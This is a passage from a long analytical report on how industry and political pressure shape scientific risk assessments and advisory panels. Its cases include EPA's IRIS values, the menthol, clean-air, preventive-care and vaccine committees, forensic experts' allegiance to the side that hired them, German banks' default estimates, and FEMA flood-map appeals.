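The timing is better evidence. OEHHA points out that the memorandum contains no new science. The volunteer studies, the committee's report and the Academies' review all existed when EPA adopted one set of values in January 2025 and when it proposed another that December. In between, EPA's leadership changed to include people who had argued the industry's side. That makes the appointments the most likely cause of the reversal. It does not establish that anyone acted in bad faith, because Beck and Dekleva may believe the argument they made as lobbyists.

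By September 2026 EPA had listed no final decision on the memorandum. It had also missed the 5 January 2026 deadline for proposing a formaldehyde rule, and the final rule is due a year after that date. Any rule will probably end up in court. On 15 September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, together with the risk finding behind it, because of errors of law and too little evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026). A decision to drop formaldehyde's cancer value would have to meet the same requirement of substantial evidence.

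### PFBS and ethylene oxide

The formaldehyde assessment took decades, but officials can also change a value in the last weeks of an assessment, as they did for PFBS, a chemical that manufacturers adopted to replace an older stain repellent. EPA's scientists had finished the assessment, and outside experts had reviewed it, when senior officials in the chemicals office reopened the choice of uncertainty factors. The version EPA published in January 2021, just before a change of president, gave ranges of toxicity values instead of single figures.

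A range would have let whoever ordered a clean-up choose the least strict value. The new administration withdrew the assessment within weeks, in February, and reissued it in April with single values. In 2023, EPA's inspector general concluded that the January version had bypassed the usual review and did not uphold the agency's commitments to scientific integrity. This is a clearer case of pressure than formaldehyde because an independent investigator examined the procedure.

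In 2016 IRIS found that ethylene oxide, which companies use to sterilise medical equipment and make other chemicals, was 30 times as potent a carcinogen as EPA had previously thought, according to Truthout's *Trump's EPA Is Questioning Its Own Legal Authority to Regulate Pollutants*. Texas regulators calculated a far lower potency, and chemical companies asked EPA to use that value instead. EPA refused, and in August 2024, in *Huntsman Petrochemical v. EPA*, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld its use of the IRIS value in a rule for chemical plants.

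Opponents then turned to the rules that depended on the value. In 2024 EPA had tightened its limits on ethylene oxide from sterilisers and large chemical plants. Industry groups argue that the Clean Air Act lets EPA review the health risk from each type of plant only once, even if scientists later discover a greater danger. EPA is now reconsidering whether it had the authority to act. Grist's *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* reports that EPA also planned to propose a weaker version of the chemical plant rule in autumn 2026, in addition to the exemptions that President Trump has granted. If the industry's reading prevails, a unit risk could rise thirtyfold without affecting any limit that EPA has already reviewed.

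### The end of IRIS

In spring 2026 David Fotouhi, EPA's deputy administrator, went beyond individual chemicals. *A huge setback* (2026), a ProPublica report republished by Salon, describes a six-page memo in which he ended the IRIS programme's work and moved toxicity assessment to the offices that write rules. He told those offices to review any of the programme's more than 500 assessments that they had used, and advised states and other outside users to consider similar reviews. EPA was also to add a disclaimer to the IRIS website saying that the values are not necessarily meant for regulation.

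Fotouhi argues that IRIS scientists are too cautious, a criticism industry has made for years. Before joining EPA, he was a lawyer for companies accused of causing toxic pollution. EPA says that he has met his ethics obligations, that the memo does not allow anyone to ignore existing rules, and that changing a permit or standard still requires public participation.

Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for chemical companies, environmental groups and EPA, expects companies to cite the memo whenever they want to resist a limit that uses an IRIS value. Companies spent years on toxicology to contest the values for chloroprene and ethylene oxide, and lost. Casting doubt on the whole programme takes little effort and applies to every chemical in the library.

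By September 2026 most employees of EPA's research office, which had housed IRIS, had moved to other offices, some to help the chemicals office with its backlog. The reorganisation has not yet sped up rulemaking. In mid-2026 EPA still had to propose rules for 14 chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act, according to the National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

The change is defensible because assessors who work beside rule-writers may answer the questions that a rule raises, and 35 years is too long to wait for a toxicity value. But a toxicologist who reports to the head of the chemicals office is easier to overrule than one in a separate research office, whichever party appoints that head.

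### What case records cannot show

Formaldehyde, chloroprene, barium, PFBS and ethylene oxide are five of the hundreds of chemicals EPA has assessed, and they are not a random sample. They attract attention because a lot of money is at stake, because somebody sued, or because an inspector or journalist investigated. Most IRIS values may never have drawn a serious challenge. These cases alone can't show what share of values have changed under pressure, or by how much.

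This selection of cases could understate the pressure, because quiet influence leaves few traces. EPA may never choose to assess a chemical, for example, or a scientist may settle on a lower figure to avoid an argument. The selection could also overstate the pressure, because people write about cases where something seems to have gone wrong and rarely about a company that complained and got nowhere. The released formaldehyde papers have a further bias, since an advocacy group requested them and one of its staff interpreted them for the press.

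The formaldehyde case also cannot show whether pressure rises with legal force. Regulators were using its cancer value long before the current evaluation, so there is no period without regulatory consequences to compare against. A better test would take a random sample of IRIS values, estimate what each one costs industry through the rules that use it, and count the challenges and revisions to each, including values that nobody has disputed.

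## Legal challenges to advisory committees and the replacement of their members

Companies and officials who cannot persuade an advisory committee can try to replace its members. Companies have to ask a court to do this, while the officials who appoint the members can often dismiss them directly. Both usually say that the members have conflicts of interest. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 gives this complaint some legal backing because it calls for committees that are "fairly balanced" in their points of view and free of inappropriate influence from special interests or the officials who appoint them.

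### The tobacco companies and the menthol report

In 2009 Congress banned flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol, which roughly three in ten American smokers preferred. It told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had just gained authority over tobacco, to set up an advisory committee that would report within a year on how menthol cigarettes affect public health. The committee had nine voting members and three non-voting members who represented tobacco manufacturers and growers. The law barred people from voting membership if they had taken money from tobacco companies in the previous 18 months, but not if they had taken it from companies that profit when people quit smoking.

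Two cigarette makers, Lorillard and R.J. Reynolds, sued in February 2011, a month before the committee delivered its report. They objected to three of the nine voting members. Leon (2014), the trial judge, set out the facts in *Lorillard Inc v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, and nobody seriously disputed them. Neal Benowitz and Jack Henningfield had both advised drug companies that sold nicotine replacements and other aids to quitting. Lawyers suing tobacco companies had also listed Benowitz as an expert witness in 585 pending cases and Henningfield in 350. Jonathan Samet, who chaired the committee, was due to testify in only two and no longer consulted for drug companies.

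The committee concluded that menthol makes people more likely to start smoking and less likely to quit, and that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. It did not find enough evidence that a menthol cigarette does more harm than an ordinary one, and it did not say how FDA should act on its conclusions.

FDA defended the three members partly by citing a government ethics official's advice that even an outright ban on menthol cigarettes could not be shown to raise demand for products that help people quit. Leon replied that this "defies common sense", since the committee's own report expected many menthol smokers to try to quit. FDA had also asked only whether the committee's advice would affect a member's witness fees in a given case. Leon considered all the cases together, reasoning that a witness committed to giving the same opinion in hundreds of trials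 has a financial reason to keep an official report from contradicting it. He found that Benowitz and Henningfield had financial conflicts and that all three members at least appeared to have them. He ordered FDA to reconstitute the committee and barred it from using the report.

Leon identified no scientific error in the report, and he accepted that the ethics laws can't disqualify every scientist who has ever testified. In *Judge Leon strikes again* (2014), Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, called the ruling misguided and urged FDA to appeal. But it is hard to reject Leon's reasoning about incentives only in this case, since critics of the committee that reviewed formaldehyde used the same reasoning to object to members who had worked for industry.

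FDA appealed and won in January 2016. Writing for the appeals court in *Lorillard, Inc., et al v. U.S. Food and Drug Admin., et al*, Williams (2016) held that the companies could not sue because the committee had not yet harmed them, and he did not decide whether its members had conflicts. FDA had issued no rule on menthol, and the law required it only to "consider" the committee's report. If FDA issued a rule, the companies could raise the members' bias then. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group that had supported the companies, had warned that such a ruling would end meaningful judicial enforcement of the laws on impartial advice.

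Although the companies lost, they had already got much of what they wanted. FDA had announced in 2015 that four members of the committee had resigned or been removed, according to Medical Xpress (2016). FDA's own scientists also reviewed the evidence separately, and outside experts reviewed their work. Because the suit was pending, the scientists did not rely on the committee's findings. When FDA proposed a ban in 2022, it again said that it had not relied directly on the committee's report, but noted that its own conclusions were generally consistent with the committee's. Agency staff without the three members' financial ties therefore reached much the same answer, which is some evidence that the conflicts had not distorted the committee's report. It isn't proof, because the staff read much of the same research and worked for the agency that had chosen the committee.

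In April 2024 the Biden administration indefinitely postponed the final rule banning menthol cigarettes, and in January 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the proposal, although published models had estimated that removing menthol cigarettes would avoid between 324,000 and 654,000 deaths by 2060. *Into the Ashtray* (Gaulkin, Petrikovsky and Clissold, 2025) recounts how the first Trump administration announced its own plan for a ban in 2018 and abandoned it after heavy opposition. The suit may explain why FDA repeated the committee's work, but it doesn't explain the six years between the appeal ruling and the proposal, or why two presidents backed away from a ban that the scientific reviews supported.

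### Fine particles and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee

Fine particles come from exhausts, power stations and fires, and are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when it sets the national limit for them. Anyone who wants a looser limit therefore has to dispute the science. EPA must also explain any departure from the advice of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, so an administration that wants a particular limit has a reason to want a committee that will recommend it.

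The committee has only seven members, so for each major pollutant EPA has usually added a larger panel of specialists. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of EPA, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees, saying the grants compromised their independence. The policy did not exclude people who worked for regulated companies. Federal courts rejected it in 2020. In October 2018 Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, disbanded the specialist panel on particles and left the work to the seven members, most of whom he had just appointed. The following April the committee told EPA that it lacked some necessary expertise and asked for the old panel or one like it. EPA instead gave it a pool of consultants who answered written questions.

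In October 2019, twenty members of the disbanded panel met without EPA, with support from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They reviewed the same draft EPA assessment as the official committee and sent the agency their advice. The official committee reported two months later. Its chair, the risk analyst Tony Cox, doubted that studies comparing death rates in more and less polluted places could show that particles caused the difference.

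In March 2021, under a new president, EPA's head Michael Regan dismissed the whole committee and appointed another, with a specialist panel. Two of the dismissed advisers, including Cox, sued under the 1972 Act, and a federal judge ruled against them. The new committee reported in March 2022. The table shows each group's recommendation for the yearly average, in micrograms per cubic metre, and EPA's response.

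| Group | Recommended limit | EPA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Disbanded panel, October 2019 | 8 to 10 | None, since it had no official role |
| Official committee, December 2019 | Keep 12 (most members) | Kept 12 in December 2020 |
| Replacement committee, March 2022 | 8 to 10 (majority), 10 to 11 (minority) | Lowered to 9 in February 2024 |

In January 2025 the second Trump administration also dismissed the members of EPA's Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. That November, EPA asked the appeals court hearing challenges to the annual fine-particle limit of 9 micrograms per cubic meter to strike it down.

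The two groups of 2019 make the best comparison because they read the same document within weeks of each other and recommended limits at least 2 micrograms per cubic meter apart. No one had to ask a scientist to alter a finding to produce that difference. Cox and his critics disagreed about what counts as proof of causation, a question that had long divided researchers, so whoever chose the members also, in effect, chose the standard of proof. Economic models of biased experts mostly assume that the expert knows the truth and distorts it, but in this case the choice of members would change the recommended limit even if every member were sincere.

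The agreement between the disbanded panel and the 2022 committee is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lianne Sheppard, who chaired the 2022 committee, and some of the specialists who advised her had sat on the disbanded panel. The 2022 committee also had new studies to consider, which EPA had summarised in a supplement. Better evidence comes from people whom neither side had picked for the purpose. EPA's career staff wrote in January 2020, under Wheeler, that the evidence could reasonably call the limit of 12 into question. In 2021 the World Health Organization cut its guideline from 10 to 5. Even the minority on the 2022 committee wanted a limit below 12. The official committee of 2019 was the outlier, and its advice made it easier for EPA to leave the limit unchanged for another three years.

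Replacing the members may not have changed the outcome. Wheeler could have kept 12 even if the committee had recommended 9, although he would have had to justify that in court. Administrators do not always follow sympathetic committees either. Most of the 2022 members also wanted the separate limit on daily averages cut from 35 to between 25 and 30, but Regan kept it at 35.

### Who controls the preventive-care panel

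The Preventive Services Task Force grades screening tests and medicines. For its first 26 years these grades were "purely advisory", in the words of the Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* (2025). The Affordable Care Act of 2010 then made its A and B grades binding on most insurers, although the Task Force's work did not change. More than 40 services now have an A or B grade, including cancer screening, nicotine patches and statins for some adults.

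Congress openly overrode one of the panel's findings in the same law that gave those findings force. In November 2009, while Congress was considering the bill, the task force lowered its grade for routine mammograms for women in their forties to C. Under the new law, insurers would no longer have had to cover them, and there was an immediate outcry. Congress wrote into the Act that insurers should disregard the breast cancer screening recommendations of "in or around November 2009", but it left the panel's members and published finding in place. The same Act required the members and their recommendations to be independent and, "to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure".

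That promise of independence became the basis of a lawsuit. Braidwood Management, a Texas company that insures about 70 employees, did not want to cover some of the recommended services, including drugs that prevent HIV infection. Under the Constitution, the president must nominate the most senior federal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Department heads may appoint lesser officers, but only if a Senate-confirmed official supervises their work. The Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints the task force. Braidwood argued that if the members were independent, they had no supervisor, so they were senior officers who had not been properly appointed, and insurers did not have to follow their recommendations.

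The constitutional challenge depended on two parts of the 2010 law. The coverage duty gave the panel's recommendations legal force, and the provision on the panel's independence appeared to prevent the Secretary from overruling them. Two lower courts accepted the argument. Under both President Biden and President Trump, the government defended the coverage duty by arguing that the panel was less independent than it appeared.

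The Supreme Court agreed with the government by six votes to three on 27 June 2025. Its opinion relied on two powers of the Secretary. He can remove members at will, because the law does not clearly restrict removal, and he can block a recommendation during the period of at least a year before coverage becomes mandatory. The Court thought "independent" was best read as protecting members from undue influence by their universities, hospitals and professional associations. Any protection it gave them from the Secretary would apply only while they were forming a recommendation. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the members were senior officers and that Congress had never clearly given the Secretary the power to appoint them.

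The Supreme Court's ruling preserved free coverage for millions of patients by confirming that a politician, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, controls the Preventive Services Task Force. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Rejects Appointments Clause Challenge to Preventative Services Task Force* says the decision potentially expands the Secretary's control. He still cannot order the task force to give a service an A or B grade, but he can dismiss members who won't and appoint others who will, which weakens that limit. Within two weeks of the ruling, his department postponed the task force's next meeting.

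### The vaccine committee

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary who won that case, had already removed all 17 members of another panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), in June 2025. ACIP advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and its recommendations can also bind insurers. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years. His appointees, 13 of whom were serving in January 2026, voted against flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal and downgraded the committee's recommendations on COVID-19 shots and on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns.

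The CDC made the largest change on 5 January 2026, when it cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children from 17 to 11 without consulting even the new committee. According to Siri's *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, the court set the cut aside partly for that reason. Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr. Panel Picks* (2026) instead attributes the cut to a committee vote in December.

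Kennedy said he replaced the members because they had financial ties to drug companies. His department added that without the removals, the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. This second reason is an argument about accountability. Voters had chosen a new government, but the previous government's appointees would have kept their majority on a committee whose votes decide what insurers must cover for most of the new government's term. *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate* (2026), published in Malone News, the newsletter of Kennedy appointee Robert Malone, describes the old arrangement as a bureaucracy entrenched against an elected administration. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who has worked with Kennedy, says the former members cared almost entirely about promoting vaccines and that the new ones brought at least some balance.

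The conflict-of-interest argument does not fit Kennedy's dismissal of all 17 members. Leon reviewed the menthol committee's members individually, looking at their clients and pending cases, and faulted FDA over three of the nine. If some of Kennedy's members had disqualifying ties, he could have removed them or kept them out of particular votes. Removing everyone makes sense if the aim is a committee with different views, which is the stated aim of the accountability argument. That argument is stronger, but it justifies control over policy, such as how much protection is worth paying for, and gives no reason to choose people who know less about vaccines.

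The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy of the federal court in Massachusetts ruled that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had probably broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires balanced membership, by choosing people who were "distinctly unqualified" for the vaccine advisory committee. Murphy suspended the 13 appointments, every vote those members had taken, and the January cut to the childhood vaccine schedule. According to the plaintiffs' statement, *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (American Academy of Pediatrics, 2026), he also blocked a directive on COVID-19 vaccines that Kennedy had issued in May 2025, before changing the committee's membership. The order is preliminary, and the full case is undecided.

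Retsef Levi, one of the suspended members, asked how a judge could think himself qualified to assess the committee's qualifications. He said the members had done their best to follow the science. Public Citizen, a consumer group on the other side of politics, had raised a similar objection earlier, when it defended FDA's committee in the menthol case. It argued that the 1972 Act does not permit courts to assess whether experts' scientific views are fairly balanced. Leon ruled in 2012 that he could hear the balance claim, but in 2014 he decided the case on conflicts of interest alone and left the balance claim, which he called "somewhat thornier", unresolved. Siri complains that the government's lawyers never put the appointees' records before the court, so Murphy ruled on their expertise without the best evidence for it.

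The government has appealed only against the suspension of the appointments, so the votes remain cancelled and the restored childhood schedule stays in place. At the appeals court hearing in Boston on 6 October 2026, some judges were uneasy about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why the law authorised blocking the appointees, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). If the government wins, Kennedy's appointees can return, but their earlier votes will not be reinstated.

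### What happens when a committee stops meeting

The vaccine committee last met in December 2025. Government lawyers say that any new members would face the same lawsuit. Experts who oppose Kennedy's changes reply that nothing prevents him from appointing members by the proper procedure, and Siri, who supports the changes, agrees that he could do so at any time. The CDC began asking for nominations in late October 2026, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags* (2026) in The Defender, the news site of an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to lead.

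The gap already has consequences because the law requires insurers to cover a vaccine only after the committee recommends it. In August 2026 FDA approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. Without a recommendation, insurers don't have to pay for it. International Business Times UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) describes a 63-year-old man with asthma whose insurer charged him $40. The duty to cover a vaccine generally starts with the first insurance year that begins at least a year after the recommendation. For calendar-year plans, a recommendation in December 2026 would require coverage from January 2028, and one made a month later would require it from January 2029. In some states pharmacists can't give a vaccine without the committee's recommendation, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after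 ACIP changes blocked*, which relays a report in the Guardian.

An official who wanted insurers to cover fewer new vaccines would therefore not need a committee that votes against them, because having no working committee would have the same effect. Nobody has shown that this is Kennedy's purpose, and the gap in the committee's work began with a court order. If the committee were purely advisory, doctors and insurers could read the evidence for themselves when it stopped meeting, but insurers' legal duty to cover new vaccines depends on its recommendations.

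### Does binding force bring political control?

In the United States, the Constitution requires members of a panel whose findings create legal duties to answer to somebody politically accountable. Under *Braidwood*, courts will look for that control and confirm it when they find it. More people can also sue when a panel's findings are binding. Lorillard and Reynolds lost their challenge over panel members' conflicts of interest because FDA was free to ignore the panel's menthol report. If the report itself had banned menthol, the companies would have had an injury, and the appeals court would probably have had to decide whether the conflicts mattered.

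The record of dismissals fits less well with the idea that panels come under pressure because of their legal weight. EPA's clean air committee does not bind the agency, yet three administrations in a row removed its members or its specialists. Regan and then the second Trump administration also dismissed EPA's Science Advisory Board, whose advice has even less legal effect. The vaccine committee and the task force had helped decide insurance coverage since 2010, but no Secretary replaced all the members of either until 2025. The legal weight of these panels hardly changed between 2018 and 2025, so it can't explain why the dismissals began when they did.

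A change in what officials thought acceptable better explains the timing. No one had established that dismissing a whole committee was illegal, and officials who did it risked little except criticism. After Wheeler disbanded the particle panel, Regan could say that he was repairing the damage, and his own mass dismissal then made the next one look normal. Panels whose recommendations are binding were not the first targets, but replacing their members now has the greatest effect, because the new members' votes can decide what millions of people pay for a test or a vaccine.

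Officials can also keep political control without changing a panel's findings. The Supreme Court has accepted that patent judges whom the government can remove only for good cause are properly supervised if a Senate-confirmed official can review their decisions. Congress could give members of a scientific panel the same protection, as long as the courts continue to allow it. The Secretary could then reject a recommendation but could not dismiss the members who made it without good cause, and anyone could compare his reasons with theirs. This was already largely possible for vaccines, because committee votes take effect only if the CDC adopts them. Kennedy could have kept the 17 members, heard their advice and had the agency publicly reject it.

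## Experiments on biased experts, and reported risks checked against outcomes

New members may change a panel's number because they already held different views, or because knowing who chose them affects how they read the evidence. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning experts to sides in an experiment, but not by studying records of dismissals.

### Experts who learn which side has hired them

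In some US states, a court can keep a sex offender confined after his sentence ends if it finds he is likely to reoffend. The prosecution and the defence each hire a psychologist or psychiatrist, who often scores the man on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). The checklist rates traits such as lack of remorse on a total scale of 0 to 40, with 30 as the usual cut-off for psychopathy. In real trials, prosecution experts averaged about 24 and defence experts about 18 for the same people, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training*. The gap could exist only because lawyers hire experts whose opinions already suit them.

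Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested experts whom lawyers had not chosen. They offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on risk scales in exchange for paid scoring work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Of these, 108 did the scoring, at $100 a file. Each believed that either the prosecution or the defence was paying, but the researchers had assigned the sides at random, and all the experts scored the same four offenders.

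Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the side made no difference.

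The gap was much smaller on the second scale, the Static-99R, which mostly counts facts such as age and previous convictions. It was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013). On the PCL-R, for three of the offenders, the prosecution expert's score was over six points higher than the defence expert's in more than a quarter of the possible pairings. The average gap in real trials was six points, so the typical gap in the experiment was probably smaller, and lawyers' choice of experts could explain the rest.

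Experts also choose whom they work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whom they would work for in capital cases. Most, 140, would work for either side or the court, and 42 would refuse all such work. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. Those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 did. The survey measured only stated willingness, but the answers suggest how a group of volunteers can differ from the profession before anyone pays them.

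Bias can also enter after scoring, when evaluators choose how to report a score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators, in which those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting a score that convey the lowest possible risk. In follow-up surveys, Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, found that participants knew about bias towards the hiring side but often did not think they were vulnerable to it.

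### Mixed results in later experiments

Later researchers mostly used a different task, judging whether a child's account of sexual abuse is credible. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reviews this work. One team produced the bias by sending participants a letter that stressed the hiring side's position, and found that asking them to consider the opposite view did not remove it. A second team used similar letters but did not produce the bias. Another experiment found the bias only in some conditions, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*. Despite that title, the researchers thought the bias was more likely when the evidence is not blatantly flawed.

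Otzipka and Volbert ran an experiment with 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. They told each participant that the defence, a lawyer for the alleged victim or the court had hired them. The credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but the defence group gave more weight to evidence against the child's statement than the victim's group did. Half the participants filled in a table to test each piece of evidence against every explanation, and this made no significant difference.

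Otzipka and Volbert's sample was smaller than the 206 participants they had planned, and more than half were students who received a voucher worth 5 or 7 euros, so they could have missed a modest effect on the ratings. Still, the original result looks less general than it did in 2013. It is best established for experienced evaluators who fill in a subjective scale for a client.

### When someone could prevent the harm

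People with no client may also report a higher probability when a mistake would have serious consequences. In *Estimating the probability of negative events* (2009), Harris, Corner and Hahn showed participants an unambiguous picture of a probability and asked how likely the event was. When someone could control the event, participants judged a very bad outcome more likely than a neutral one, although the picture was the same.

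Harris and colleagues explain this by the unequal consequences of mistakes. Suppose an engineer thinks that a dam's yearly chance of failure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 percent. If errors in either direction are equally bad, the best single figure is 5 percent. If underestimating by a point is four times as bad as overestimating by a point, the best figure is 8 percent, because the truth is four times as likely to lie below it as above it. The reported figure rises even though the engineer's beliefs stay the same.

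A panel member who expects blame for missing a disaster faces similar consequences, although Harris and colleagues tested the effect of control over an event, not blame for it. A panel can avoid much of the confusion by publishing its range of beliefs and leaving the margin of safety to officials. If both add a margin, the final limit will be stricter than either intended.

### What carries over to a public panel

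The forensic experts worked alone, and each believed that one side was paying. Members of an assessment panel have colleagues who may disagree with them, and outsiders can read and criticize their reasons. Some Australian courts make opposing experts meet and work through their differences before trial, according to *Adversarial allegiance* (2015). A panel does something similar if its members hold differing views, but not if one side has filled it. None of these experiments tested a group, so the size of the effect on a panel is unknown.

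The survey experiment on IPCC authors is closer to panel work, and respondents did not favour comments that the researchers had attributed to the respondents' own governments. Nobody had hired them to help those governments, which may be the important difference from the forensic experiments. The forensic results therefore apply more directly to consultants who submit alternative toxicity values for a company than to the panel members who read them.

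The contrast between the two scales probably carries over to scientific assessment. An assessor who chooses among studies, organs, curves and uncertainty factors has at least as much room for judgement as someone rating remorse. Fixing those choices before anyone knows the resulting number should leave less room for a sponsor's wishes to influence the expert, even unconsciously. The experiments don't measure how the bias grows with the money at stake, because every participant received roughly the same small fee. Banks provide better evidence on that question.

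### German banks' estimates of default

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. The older rules required capital equal to a flat 8 percent of the unsecured amount of an ordinary German company loan. From 2007 an international agreement, Basel II, let banks with approved models use a formula instead. The formula's main input is the bank's own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default within a year. A lower estimate reduces the required capital, most steeply for the safest borrowers.

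Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared these estimates with actual defaults from 2008 to 2012, using the central bank's records of large loans. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 chose the formula. Supervisors approved their models one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank reported estimates for all these groups, but only some of the estimates determined its capital requirement.

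Estimates that did not affect capital were close to actual defaults in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. Estimates that did affect capital were too low in every year, averaging 1.8 percent while between 2.1 and 3.0 percent of the borrowers defaulted each year. The recession alone can't explain the difference, because both kinds of loan went through it and the gap persisted into the recovery.

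Some firms borrowed from several banks at once, so the banks' estimates of a firm's chance of default can be compared more closely. For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they counted towards the bank's capital requirement. Around the middle of the range, a cut of that size lowers the requirement by roughly an eighth to a sixth.

Behn and colleagues also sorted the loans under the formula into four groups according to the bank's estimate.

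| Bank's estimate of yearly default | Actual defaults compared with estimate | Capital required per €100 unsecured | Capital required at the actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 percent. About 70 percent of that increase comes from the loans they rated safest.

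The tenfold figure probably overstates the bias, because sorting loans by the estimates collects the accidental underestimates in the lowest group. But accidental errors would also make the estimates in the highest group too high, and those were too low as well. Comparing the same firm at different banks avoids this problem, so 22 to 29 percent is a better measure of how much the incentive changed the estimates.

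Behn and colleagues, writing in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, also found that the bias was larger at banks that gained more from it. Banks with little spare capital gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks did for the same firm in the same year, and the understatement disappeared in the group with the most capital. Banks that earned more of their income from lending, and so had more to gain, also gave lower estimates. This is unusually direct evidence that a larger stake in an estimate produces a larger bias.

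The extra error came from new loans, not just from banks rewriting old estimates when the formula took effect. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform missed actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than estimates for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that staff had less reason to record unfavourable information that a model could not collect by itself, such as doubts about a firm's managers. They do not allege fraud. Yet the banks charged higher interest on loans under the formula, which suggests that whoever set the prices knew about the risk. The average rates were 8.8 percent against 7.9 percent, though these figures cover only a small part of the sample.

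A bank that estimates its own borrowers' risk saves money when the estimate is low, unlike the members of an independent panel. It is more like a company that supplies data to a panel, for example by measuring exposure in its own factories or paying for animal studies. Bank supervisors resemble the panel's reviewers. They approved the banks' models in advance and required yearly checks against actual defaults, but the estimates stayed too low for five years.

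### Appeals against flood maps

Property owners can gain from a low estimate of flood risk, but they do not produce the flood maps. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maps the parts of the United States with at least a 1 percent chance of flooding in any year. Owners there generally have to buy flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage. After FEMA issues a preliminary map, owners and local governments have 90 days to appeal, according to the agency's *Community Members' Guide to Initiating Map Revisions*. An appeal has to show a scientific or technical error in the map.

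Lea and Pralle (2021), in *To Appeal and Amend*, overlaid preliminary and current flood maps on building outlines and found that the high-risk zones had a net loss of more than 20,000 buildings. Changes were more common where homes were worth more, buildings were newer and a larger share of residents were white. New York City argued that FEMA should remove about 26,500 properties from the 2013 preliminary maps, according to Route Fifty's *Scrambling for High Ground in FEMA Flood Map Disputes* (2015).

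Many of these appeals may have been right, and correcting a real error is a legitimate part of review. But property owners, like the manufacturers that dispute toxicity values, have no reason to look for mistakes that benefit them. Poorer places may also be left with mistakes that richer places would have had corrected.

Floods could eventually show whether the changes were justified. If FEMA was right to remove 20,000 buildings, fewer than 200 of them should flood in an average year. But a single storm can flood thousands of houses, and then none may flood for a decade, so a fair count would take many years. Lea and Pralle measured who gets map changes and in which direction, but not how many of the changes were mistakes.

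### China's place in the Doing Business rankings

Until 2021 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, a yearly ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. No law depended on a country's rank, but governments cared about it. In 2021 the Bank's board released an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale (World Bank, *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business*, 2021). For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed about 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen people.

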